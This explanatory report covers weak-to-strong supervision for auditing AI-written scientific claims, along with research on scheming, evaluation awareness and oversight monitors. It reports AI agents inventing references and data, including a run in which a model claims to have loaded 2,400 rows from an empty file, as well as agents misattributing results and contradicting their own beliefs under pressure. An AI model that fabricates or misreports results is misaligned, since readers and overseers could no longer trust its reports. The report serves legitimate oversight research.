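# Weak-to-strong supervision for detecting unsupported scientific claims by stronger AI models

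## What would it mean to audit a strong model's scientific claims with a weak grader?

Language models now write scientific reports, and some also run the experiments. They produce far more than people can read closely, so other models do a growing share of the checking. Weak-to-strong supervision is one way to train such a checker. A small model that people trust, the weak grader, labels scientific claims as supported or unsupported by the evidence offered for them. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels and then judges the claims of an audited model. Ideally, the student learns to recognise unsupported claims, including some that the grader would have labelled as supported.

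The training step is called fine-tuning. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning continues the training with a much smaller set of examples, each paired with a label, the answer the trainer wants. The model produces an answer, and a program measures how far it is from the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next answer closer. This works the same way whether the label is right or wrong, which causes most of the problems with weak-to-strong supervision.

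In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper that gave the field its name, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned large models, the students, on labels from much smaller models, the graders. The students usually outperformed their graders. The small models stood in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers were optimistic because the labels only need to elicit capabilities the student already has. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use the same arrangement with a grader of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. In an audit, the small model is the actual grader rather than a stand-in for humans.

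People who study AI risk worry that a capable model might scheme, meaning that it pursues goals of its own while appearing to cooperate. A smaller model knows less but may be unable to scheme, which is a reason to use it as the grader. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this argument "scheming inability". A model's test score is also a poor guide to its later behaviour if the model can tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and the models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing.

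The evidence on size is mixed, though, so a small grader still needs checking. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that internal signs of test awareness rose steadily with model size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no steady trend across 11 models, and in two model families the signal fluctuated or weakened as the models grew.

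It seems fairly clear that making a model larger does not make it more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared 27 models. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right (a rank correlation of 0.87), but they were, if anything, more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

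The small model can still be wrong, but all this makes its errors more likely to be plain mistakes. It also has to be accurate enough for its labels to be informative, and small models meet that standard on simpler checking tasks. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a 770-million-parameter checker that matched GPT-4 at comparing claims with documents, at one four-hundredth of the cost. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter model with web search to reach 76.4% accuracy on real-world claims, outperforming earlier systems built on much larger models.

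### Three claims to audit

- Claim A: a report states that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and cites a paper for it, complete with authors, journal and year. No such paper exists.
- Claim B: an AI research agent reports that its new method reached 91% accuracy. The figure is real and stands in the agent's own result files, but a different experiment produced it. The new method reached 84%.
- Claim C: a report concludes that a drug works better in women than in men, because a trial found a statistically significant effect in women (p = 0.03) and none in men (p = 0.20). Every number is correct. But two p-values on either side of a threshold do not establish a difference between two groups. The analysts had to test the difference itself, and a grader that lacks this piece of statistics will find nothing wrong.

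The examples are invented, but researchers have looked for all three kinds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) searched 111 million references for papers that do not exist. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the runs that produced them. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see which ones AI reviewers would notice. One of the errors was the removal of a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires.

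### The audit, step by step

1. A program splits the report into single claims. One sentence in *MiniCheck*, about airlines blaming delays on weather and labour problems, breaks into four separate facts, and the source document fails to support just one of them. Left whole, such sentences can slip by: *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes composite claims that passed on partial evidence. Splitting is not always necessary, since the MiniCheck model learned to check several facts at once and did as well without it.

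2. The program attaches to each claim the evidence offered for it, such as the cited paper, the result file or the table. This matters more than it sounds. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that splitting helped considerably when each piece came with its own evidence. When they repeated the whole pile of evidence under every piece, splitting brought no gain and often did harm.

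3. The weak grader reads each claim with its evidence and labels it. In practice it returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. MiniCheck's default is 0.5: above that the claim counts as supported, and one supporting document is enough.

4. The strong student trains on the claims, the evidence and the grader's labels. Judging scientific support does seem to be something that models can learn this way: in *RIGOURATE* (2026), fine-tuning substantially improved models at rating how far a claim overstates its evidence.

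5. The student scores new claims, which the grader has never labelled.

6. People examine the claims that the student flags.

The last step, in which a person checks the flagged claims, can fail too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found, on average, 2.6 of nine major errors. Those reviewers didn't have the suspicious sentences flagged for them, so people in an audit should do better. But someone who doesn't know the statistics behind claim C could still accept it after it was flagged.

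### Which model judges which

The student that auditors fine-tune on the weak labels to judge claims can be a separate model, a copy of the audited model, or the audited model itself, which then judges its own claims. A copy or the audited model itself may retain any information the audited model had about a claim's weaknesses, but it may also share that model's errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this price into a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models each accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is then

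p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the worse model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many. A model that makes the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as an author has ρ = 1 and p₁ = p₂, so it catches none of its own mistakes when it reviews its claims. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on weak labels helps only to the extent that it makes the copy's mistakes as a judge differ from the original's mistakes as an author.

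Different models may still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

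Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the arrangements more directly, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. The author model did about as well reviewing its own work in the same conversation as in a fresh session. The best outside reviewer did not do significantly better than the fresh session, but it caught partly different errors. One fresh-session review and one outside review together found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two fresh sessions of the author model. Two reviews by the outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer, not from using two different models. Song trained none of these reviewers on weak labels, so the experiment is evidence about which reviewer to use, but not about what that training adds.

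### Unsupported, false and dishonest

An unsupported claim is one that the evidence offered for it does not justify. A false claim is one that does not match the facts. The two come apart in both directions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A report gives a measurement exactly as the result file records it, and the measurement was sound | A careful trial finds that a drug works, but the result was a fluke that larger trials later expose |
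| Unsupported | Claim A: a lack of vitamin C does cause scurvy, but the cited paper does not exist | Claim B: the new method did not reach 91%, and the figure comes from another experiment |

Claim C belongs in the bottom row, but nobody can say in which column. The drug may well work better in women, though the trial has not shown that it does. A careful splitter would divide Claim A into a true statement about scurvy and a false statement that a certain paper exists.

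The audit's labels describe the rows of the table, and treating them as verdicts on truth leads to false accusations. Results from a checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues give an idea of how many. The checker certifies a number when it can find the right source in the agent's files. Human annotators traced 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample, and 72% in another, to a proper source. Even a number with no source in the files is not necessarily invented, since the agent may have computed it without saving it. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

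Honesty is a separate matter. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it believes. If the agent behind claim B mixed up two files, its report is untruthful but honest. If it saw the 84% and reported the 91% anyway, it was dishonest, although the wording of the report is the same in both cases.

A weak grader sees a claim and its evidence but not the strong model's beliefs, so a flag from a student trained on the grader's labels is not evidence that the strong model lied. Researchers mostly handle the question of whether a language model believes anything by defining belief. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and they count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*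 (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition where no method reveals what a model takes to be true. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason. They also noted that a system rewarded for honesty can pass the honesty check by coming to believe a falsehood it gains from.

### Missing evidence and missing ability

A grader can pass a bad claim because it never saw the relevant evidence, or because it saw the evidence and could not follow it. Research on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, distinguishes these cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses "information asymmetry" for when the judge cannot read a text that the debaters can, and "capability asymmetry" for when the judge is a weaker model.

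Debate has helped judges who lack information more consistently than judges who lack ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate improved the verdicts of judges who could not see the source article, though it did no better than giving them the article. On mathematics, logic and other tasks with no hidden text, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also studied a gap in ability. Debate raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but results for weaker AI judges were mixed, with no comparable gain in most settings.

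Claim A is a problem of access. A very small model with a good library index can discover that a paper does not exist, or at least that nobody can find it. Claim B is also mostly a problem of access, because the grader needs the result files, labelled well enough to show which run produced which number. Claim C is a problem of ability, since everything the grader needs is already on the page. Attaching evidence, the second step of the audit, deals with access. Training a stronger student on the grader's labels may help with ability, but it is least likely to succeed on claim C.

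### How to score an audit

Four measures describe how well an audit detects unsupported claims. Recall is the share of all unsupported claims that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the audit gives a randomly chosen unsupported claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

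Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and the audit flags 80 of those along with 40 supported ones. Recall is 80%, the false-positive rate is 4.4% and precision is 67%. Now suppose only 10 claims are unsupported, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. The audit flags 8 unsupported claims and about 44 supported ones, so precision drops to 15%, and the people who check the flagged claims spend most of their time on false alarms.

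Recall is the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing about the errors that nobody flagged. One solution is to plant known errors and count how many a system catches. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, but nobody checked whether the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct, so its precision is unknown.

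It also helps to check what a paper counts as a positive. The checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues has a precision of 92%, but this is the share of its certificates that are correct, not the share of its flags. For Gorbett and colleagues, a false positive is a false claim that a model accepts, which an audit would count as a miss.

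## What unsupported scientific claims do AI systems make, and which could a small model recognise?

A weak grader is useful only if it can detect the errors that AI systems make. Researchers who audited AI-written papers in 2025 and 2026 found invented references and data, but more often they found papers that didn't match the work behind them. Whether a small model can notice such a mismatch depends largely on which files it can read.

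### How often audits find problems

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 numerical results and figure labels in 144 AI-written papers that came with code. The agent compared each claim with the code and the stored logs, and ran the code when reading it wasn't enough. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. "Fabricated" here means any discrepancy between the paper and what the code does or produces, so it includes ordinary bugs. Human experts reviewed the agent's 144 flags in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications the agent had missed, so its recall is unknown.

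The share of papers containing at least one fabrication varied widely by source. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. Of its papers in the sample, 81.5% of the rejected ones and 59.3% of the accepted ones contained a fabrication. For FARS, a fully automated research system, the share was 10% of 30 papers. *FARS* (2026), the paper on that system, reports that an integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of 140 papers, or 27.9%. The two audits used different samples and criteria, so neither number is the system's true error rate.

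In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran five research systems, including their own, three times on each of five problems from computer systems research, producing 75 papers. They reran the submitted code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, and looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Language models voted on whether the code broke the task's rules and whether the method described in the paper matched the code. People then checked a sample of the flags for mismatches between method and code, and all of the other flags.

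The reported score held up in 42 of the 60 papers where the researchers could test it. Across the four outside systems, up to 21% of a system's references did not exist, and the described method matched the code in as few as 3 of 15 papers. The researchers' own system did best on every check, with no invented references among 337 and 14 of 15 methods matching the code. The researchers designed both that system and the audit, so the comparison deserves some caution.

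The failures mostly came from how each system was built. The two systems that wrote references from the model's memory invented many of them, while those that retrieved references from databases invented few or none. In the system with the worst match between method and code, the agent that wrote the paper had no information about how the program worked, and it made up names and descriptions for the algorithm.

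The share of papers that pass an integrity check also depends on which model judges them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent publications. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. On a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

The two claim-level studies disagree on how common hard-coded values are, that is, results typed into the program instead of computed. In the benchmark, the official judge marked 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code as failed, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. Chen and colleagues found that hard-coded or simulated values made up 44.6% of the largest class of fabrications. Their sample included systems from 2024 and 2025, and they used different categories. The mix of errors probably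 changes between generations of agents, so a grader trained on last year's errors may look for the wrong ones.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to a proper source. They found 47 only under a different experiment, metric or run, and found no source for the remaining 6. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real values in the wrong place. Correcting for the sampling method lowers this share to 81%. Both annotators belonged to the research team, but they agreed closely on the 48 numbers they both labelled.

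Some of these mix-ups are ordinary. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but that value was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. The only match for a reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 was a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Meng and colleagues found the same thing in one of their systems, AI Scientist-v2. It tries many variants of a program, and its writing model receives scores from every stage. In one paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a score from a side experiment. This is almost exactly claim B. Four of the system's seven failed scores had this cause.

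### Why finding a number is not enough

The obvious automated check, searching the agent's files for the reported number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled samples. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search finds it. The files also contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. When the researchers shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, making them certainly wrong, 88% still matched a number in the files.

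Their alternative is a program, with no learned model in it, that tries to establish where the number came from.

1. It collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value, and sets aside bulk data.

2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry, such as column names and file paths. If C is the set of words around the number and E the set that labels the entry, the score is

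   s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

   If 3 of 10 words around a number also appear in an entry's four-word label, the score is 3/√(11 × 10), or about 0.29.

3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the number only if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The best match, an entry called half_chain_entropy_bits with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

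Comparing the words is the main safeguard against misattribution, and it raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys guard against made-up values. They cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The tradeoff is that the program certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers it had missed. For 13, the program found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers, which reduced the overlap. For 18, another entry scored higher, often a log line or one with a generic name. The remaining 6 were in dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

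Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but it also accepted more unsupported ones. Given the passage and the three best-matching entries, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers and accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The program accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted in the data the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 were traceable.

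A program with no knowledge of science was better than a frontier model at rejecting misattributed numbers, because it required labels to match. This is fairly encouraging for weak grading, but the program needs the result files and only works if the agent has named things sensibly.

### "Not verified" is not "false"

Most of the numbers that this program left uncertified were fine, and the same holds for audits that cover more than numbers. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited four research systems on three tasks and sorted their claims into supported, drifted (the evidence contradicts the claim) and unverifiable. With a fixed search budget, the audit classed 198 of 706 records as unverifiable. A stronger search, using GPT-6 Astra with web access, found support for 135 of the 198 (about two thirds) and a mismatch in 35 (roughly one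 in six), and left 28 open.

Their human review supports the same conclusion. People re-examined 20 selected records and changed six of the labels, all to "supported". In five of those cases, they had recovered a run record that the automated audit lacked.

A failed rerun does not necessarily show that a reported score is unsupported. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, one system's papers did badly on reproducing scores partly because five of its programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them.

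If the weak grader has only two labels and marks a claim as unsupported whenever it fails to find the evidence, a strong student trained on those labels may learn to flag untidy record-keeping. This labelling rule would also flag some agents far more often than others. The provenance program certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven. Some of that gap reflects real differences in traceability, but an uncertified number is not necessarily an error.

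A third label, "not verified", avoids the problem. A person or a better search can check the claims with that label, which stay out of the training data until someone has settled them. Chen and colleagues kept such a category. If they had counted their unverifiable claims as fabricated, their reported fabrication rate would have risen from 21.2% to 50%.

### Invented data

AI agents sometimes invent things when they cannot complete a task honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 tasks that an agent cannot complete without misconduct, such as analysing a data file that has column names but no data. The right response is to stop and explain. The researchers ran seven models on every task, for 231 runs, and human annotators labelled the reports and execution traces against checklists written in advance. The annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). In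 total, 34.2% of runs either involved explicit misconduct or were badly done but not dishonest.

Problems were most common in tasks that required a particular tool or protocol (95% of runs) and tasks with missing data (81%). When data was missing, all seven models generated synthetic data instead of stopping, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. In one run, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file, computed vibration and temperature statistics for machines that did not exist, and issued a maintenance schedule. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. No run failed the tasks about peeking at test data or reporting only favourable metrics.

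These rates measure how agents behave when someone has set a trap for them, not how often ordinary AI research contains invented data. They do show how much detection depends on access to the file. A very small model could notice that the file is empty, while a brilliant reader who sees only the report might not suspect anything.

In another run, with a subtler failure, the Kimi model analysed how flame speed changes with pressure and found a sudden jump in the data that contradicts the expected physics. It split the data at the jump, fitted one part almost perfectly, and presented the jump as evidence of "two distinct combustion regimes". Its analysis did not consider measurement error. A grader would need to know some combustion physics to object.

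### Claims that go further than the study

Agents that only write up existing results can report numbers very accurately. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *Scientist Crew*, had two people audit five finished papers by hand, two from their own multi-agent system and three from a single agent. The raters found one wrong number in 618. The agents were given small, complete sets of results or notes, which probably explains much of the contrast with agents that run their own research.

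The errors that survived were mostly overstatements. One abstract claimed that label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", when the study had tested only one, logistic regression. The raters found five such sentences and accepted 173 others.

The system's own auditor had let this kind of sentence through because it checked sentences against a list of claims that the data supported. It found the claim about logistic regression and accepted the wider wording. Nguyen and Bagci then had the auditor list what the study had not tested, and it caught four of the five sentences, up from three. They wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so the improvement needs a fresh test. But a weak grader that works from a list of supported claims is likely to miss the same kind of sentence.

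An explanation can also be wrong when the result is right. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents whether a light sensor in ice could distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of their photons. The data came from a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini models, the agent reached a correct-looking result and defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

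Three of the Claude agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration, which at 10 metres was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, including a few late ones that lengthened the event, so most of its light fell in the first quarter. In a fixed one-nanosecond window, the share was higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17). At 25 metres, the agents' own measure no longer distinguished the two particles.

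Eulig's check uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a distance that the agent had not used as evidence, then compares that prediction with the data. This flagged four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required someone who already knew what to measure. Eulig labelled the runs alone and designed the checks afterwards, so the study shows that this error occurs but not how often. An explanation can also pass the check and still be wrong. A small model might be able to compare the prediction with the data, but deriving the prediction from the explanation requires some knowledge of physics.

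### What a small model can learn

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceJudge*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model and a much larger one, GPT-5.5, on the same scientific sentences. The material was 3,333 AI-written paragraphs, each with the text, captions or images that should support it. A grader had to mark every sentence as supported or name one of four errors:

- Wrong entity: the sentence credits Figure 5 with something that Figure 4 shows.
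- Overstated scope: it presents one local result as true of all the experiments.
- Contradiction: it reverses a relation that the evidence reports.
- Unsupported cause: it adds a causal or mechanistic explanation that the evidence doesn't contain.

The researchers scored each type by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. Plain accuracy would be useless here because about 90% of the training sentences were supported. A grader that approved everything would be right about 90% of the time on such data and catch no unsupported claims.

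| Error type | 8B model, untrained | 8B model, fine-tuned | 8B model, fine-tuned with planted errors | GPT-5.5, simple prompt | GPT-5.5, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Overstated scope | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Unsupported cause | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

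Before training, the small model was almost useless. After training on correctly labelled examples, it beat the larger model, GPT-5.5, on three of the four types. This shows that a small model can learn to recognise these errors when the evidence is in front of it, but not that 8 billion parameters are as good as many more, because GPT-5.5 received no such training. Training on the planted errors taught the small model to catch five mistaken figure and table references that it had previously accepted.

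The scores are probably too high because the researchers used the same 333 paragraphs to choose their models and to report these results. Contradictions were also rare, perhaps 20 in that set, so a few sentences could change the score noticeably. Their full system, which combined seven graders including GPT-5.5, scored 0.87 on those paragraphs and 0.69 in the official competition, where it still came first. That score is the average of F1 and the share of paragraphs in which the system got every sentence right.

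These results and the success of MiniCheck, a small checker, suggest that a small grader is realistic for claims whose evidence fits on a page or two. They don't yet show how much a strong student gains from the grader's labels. Cai and colleagues trained on clean labels, and a weak grader's labels will be worse.

### When the grader has only the text

Reading the paper alone can still turn up suspicious cases. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method that flags papers with invented tables by looking for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers. It measures these mismatches using likelihoods from a language model. Older base models sometimes worked better for this than heavily instruction-tuned models, which tended to smooth over inconsistencies. The authors recommend using the method to choose which papers people should examine, not to prove fabrication.

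*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) measured broken connections across whole papers, such as claims that nothing leads up to and sections that repeat earlier ones. The measures identified the AI-written paper in 85.9% of 390 pairs of AI-written and human-written papers. But the measures detect authorship, and an AI-written paper can be sound.

The text alone is often not enough to tell whether an individual claim is supported. Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers, which mostly analysed the text and not the code, missed more than 85% of the fabrications that the team's own method detected.

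### What a grader needs to see each error

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested detection with this kind of evidence, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement based on the nature of the error. Researchers have rarely tested small models directly, so several entries combine the two.

| What the grader needs | Error | Could a small model recognise it? | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
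| The text alone | Invented table | Perhaps well enough to select papers for review | Measured for whole papers; inferred for small models |
| The text alone | A sentence that conflicts with the paper's own table | Probably, if the conflict is explicit | Inferred |
| The source | Reference that does not exist (claim A) | Yes, with a database search | Measured for database searches with a large model's help; inferred for small models |
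| The source | Wrong entity, overstated scope, contradiction or unsupported cause | Often: F1 of 0.67 to 0.83 for an 8B model | Measured, on data also used to choose the model |
| The run logs | Real number from the wrong experiment (claim B) | Probably, if the files have clear labels | Measured for a simple program and a large model; inferred for small models |
| The run logs and data files | Synthetic data in place of missing data | Yes, if it can see that the file is empty | Inferred |
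| The run logs and code | Method that does not match the code | Only in simple cases | Measured for large models; inferred for small ones |
| Expert understanding | Claim wider than the study, where nobody has listed the study's limits | Sometimes | Measured for a larger model on five sentences; inferred for small models |
| Expert understanding | Correct result with a wrong explanation | Unlikely without a prediction to test | Measured for a test designed by an expert, on seven cases; inferred for small models |
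| Expert understanding | Faulty statistical reasoning (claim C), or an anomaly explained away | Unlikely | Inferred |

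## How can a strong model outperform the weak grader that trained it?

A strong student is more useful than its weak grader only if it departs from the grader's labels mostly where they are wrong. If it matched every label, it would repeat all of the grader's mistakes, and auditors might as well use the grader alone. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues showed that strong students often do depart from their labels in this way, and many later studies use their design.

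### Three models and three kinds of task

The design compares three models:

1. The weak grader is a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on clean labels. It then labelled examples that it had not seen in training.
2. The strong student is a larger model that they fine-tuned on the grader's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, which they fine-tuned on clean labels. It estimates how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

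The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

Most of the tests used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether one passage follows from another. One, SciQ, contains science questions. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and balanced them so that guessing would score 50%. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model read a game's moves and had to produce the best next one. The last task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use these predictions to train assistants such as ChatGPT.

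### Performance gap recovered

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − grader) / (ceiling − grader).

If the grader is right on 60% of claims, the student on 72% and the ceiling on 80%, then PGR = (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6, so the student has closed 60% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its grader, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

PGR doesn't show which errors the student corrected. Over 100 claims, the grader in this example makes 40 errors and the student makes 28. PGR is 0.6 whether the student corrected 12 of the grader's errors and added none, or corrected 20 and added 8 of its own.

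### How much of the gap the students closed

With ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, students outperformed their graders in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak graders; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest graders; sometimes above 40% when grader and student were close in size |
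| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never above 20% |

PGR rose with the size of the student on the language datasets but fell in chess. Some chess students trained on labels from very weak graders did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Auditors should therefore compare the student with the strong model before fine-tuning as well as with the grader.

Because the chess results were good for small gaps and poor for large ones, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new data for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes. This improved PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. In early tests it helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling.

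Extra training on text prediction did help in reward modelling. Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the conversations and replies in the dataset, without the human preferences. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. Auditors could do something similar by first training the student on unlabelled scientific reports and the evidence behind them.

Correct labels on easy problems may not be enough to teach a model to solve hard ones. Chess models fine-tuned with correct labels on only easy puzzles improved on average, but they did no better than untrained models on the hardest puzzles. On the language datasets, however, large models that learned from easy examples often did well.

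### Which task is a scientific audit most like?

None of these tests involved auditing scientific reports, so choosing the closest task is a judgement. Checking a claim against a page of evidence is most like the language tasks, because it is a yes-or-no question, the model can see the evidence, and several of the 22 datasets contain nearly the same question about everyday passages. Checking claim A (the paper that does not exist) and claim B (the figure from the wrong experiment) fits this description if the grader has the relevant evidence.

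Checking Claim C, the faulty comparison of p-values, is more like chess because the grader has to work out whether the comparison is valid. If it can't, its labels contain little information about this kind of error. Deciding whether a sentence overstates a study is more like reward modelling, since careful people can disagree about it.

The language results are probably a fair guide to routine checks, but they are likely too optimistic about the errors that auditors would most want a strong student to find.

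### Pointing to a concept the student already has

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student learned before fine-tuning. A large model trained on a great deal of text can probably already tell whether a claim follows from its evidence. It therefore needs only enough examples from the grader to identify this as the task the trainer wants done, not to learn how to do it.

At least two rules fit a set of weak labels: "the evidence supports this claim" and "the grader would approve this claim". The second fits better because it also accounts for the grader's mistakes. But if the strong model already represents the first rule, fine-tuning can reach it with much smaller changes to the model. Researchers at EleutherAI, who repeated the experiment with open models, compare this to Bayesian reasoning, where a conclusion depends on both the data and a prior expectation. Here the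 strong model's prior favours the correct rule, even though the grader's rule fits the data better.

Several results support this account. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with correct answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models, so most of the necessary knowledge was already in those models.

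The researchers also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) without changing the model. A probe trained on clean labels reached 72% accuracy on the original strong models, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on clean labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on weak labels and then trained the probe on clean ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so an auditor with some clean labels might get more accurate verdicts from a probe.

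Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested when this ability appears. They took 154 snapshots from the initial training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, both open models, and trained each to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a smaller model as the grader. The earliest snapshots did not outperform their graders after this training, but later ones did, until the gains levelled off. Accuracy after training on the weak labels closely tracked how well a linear probe could detect helpfulness or harmlessness in the snapshot beforehand (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness).

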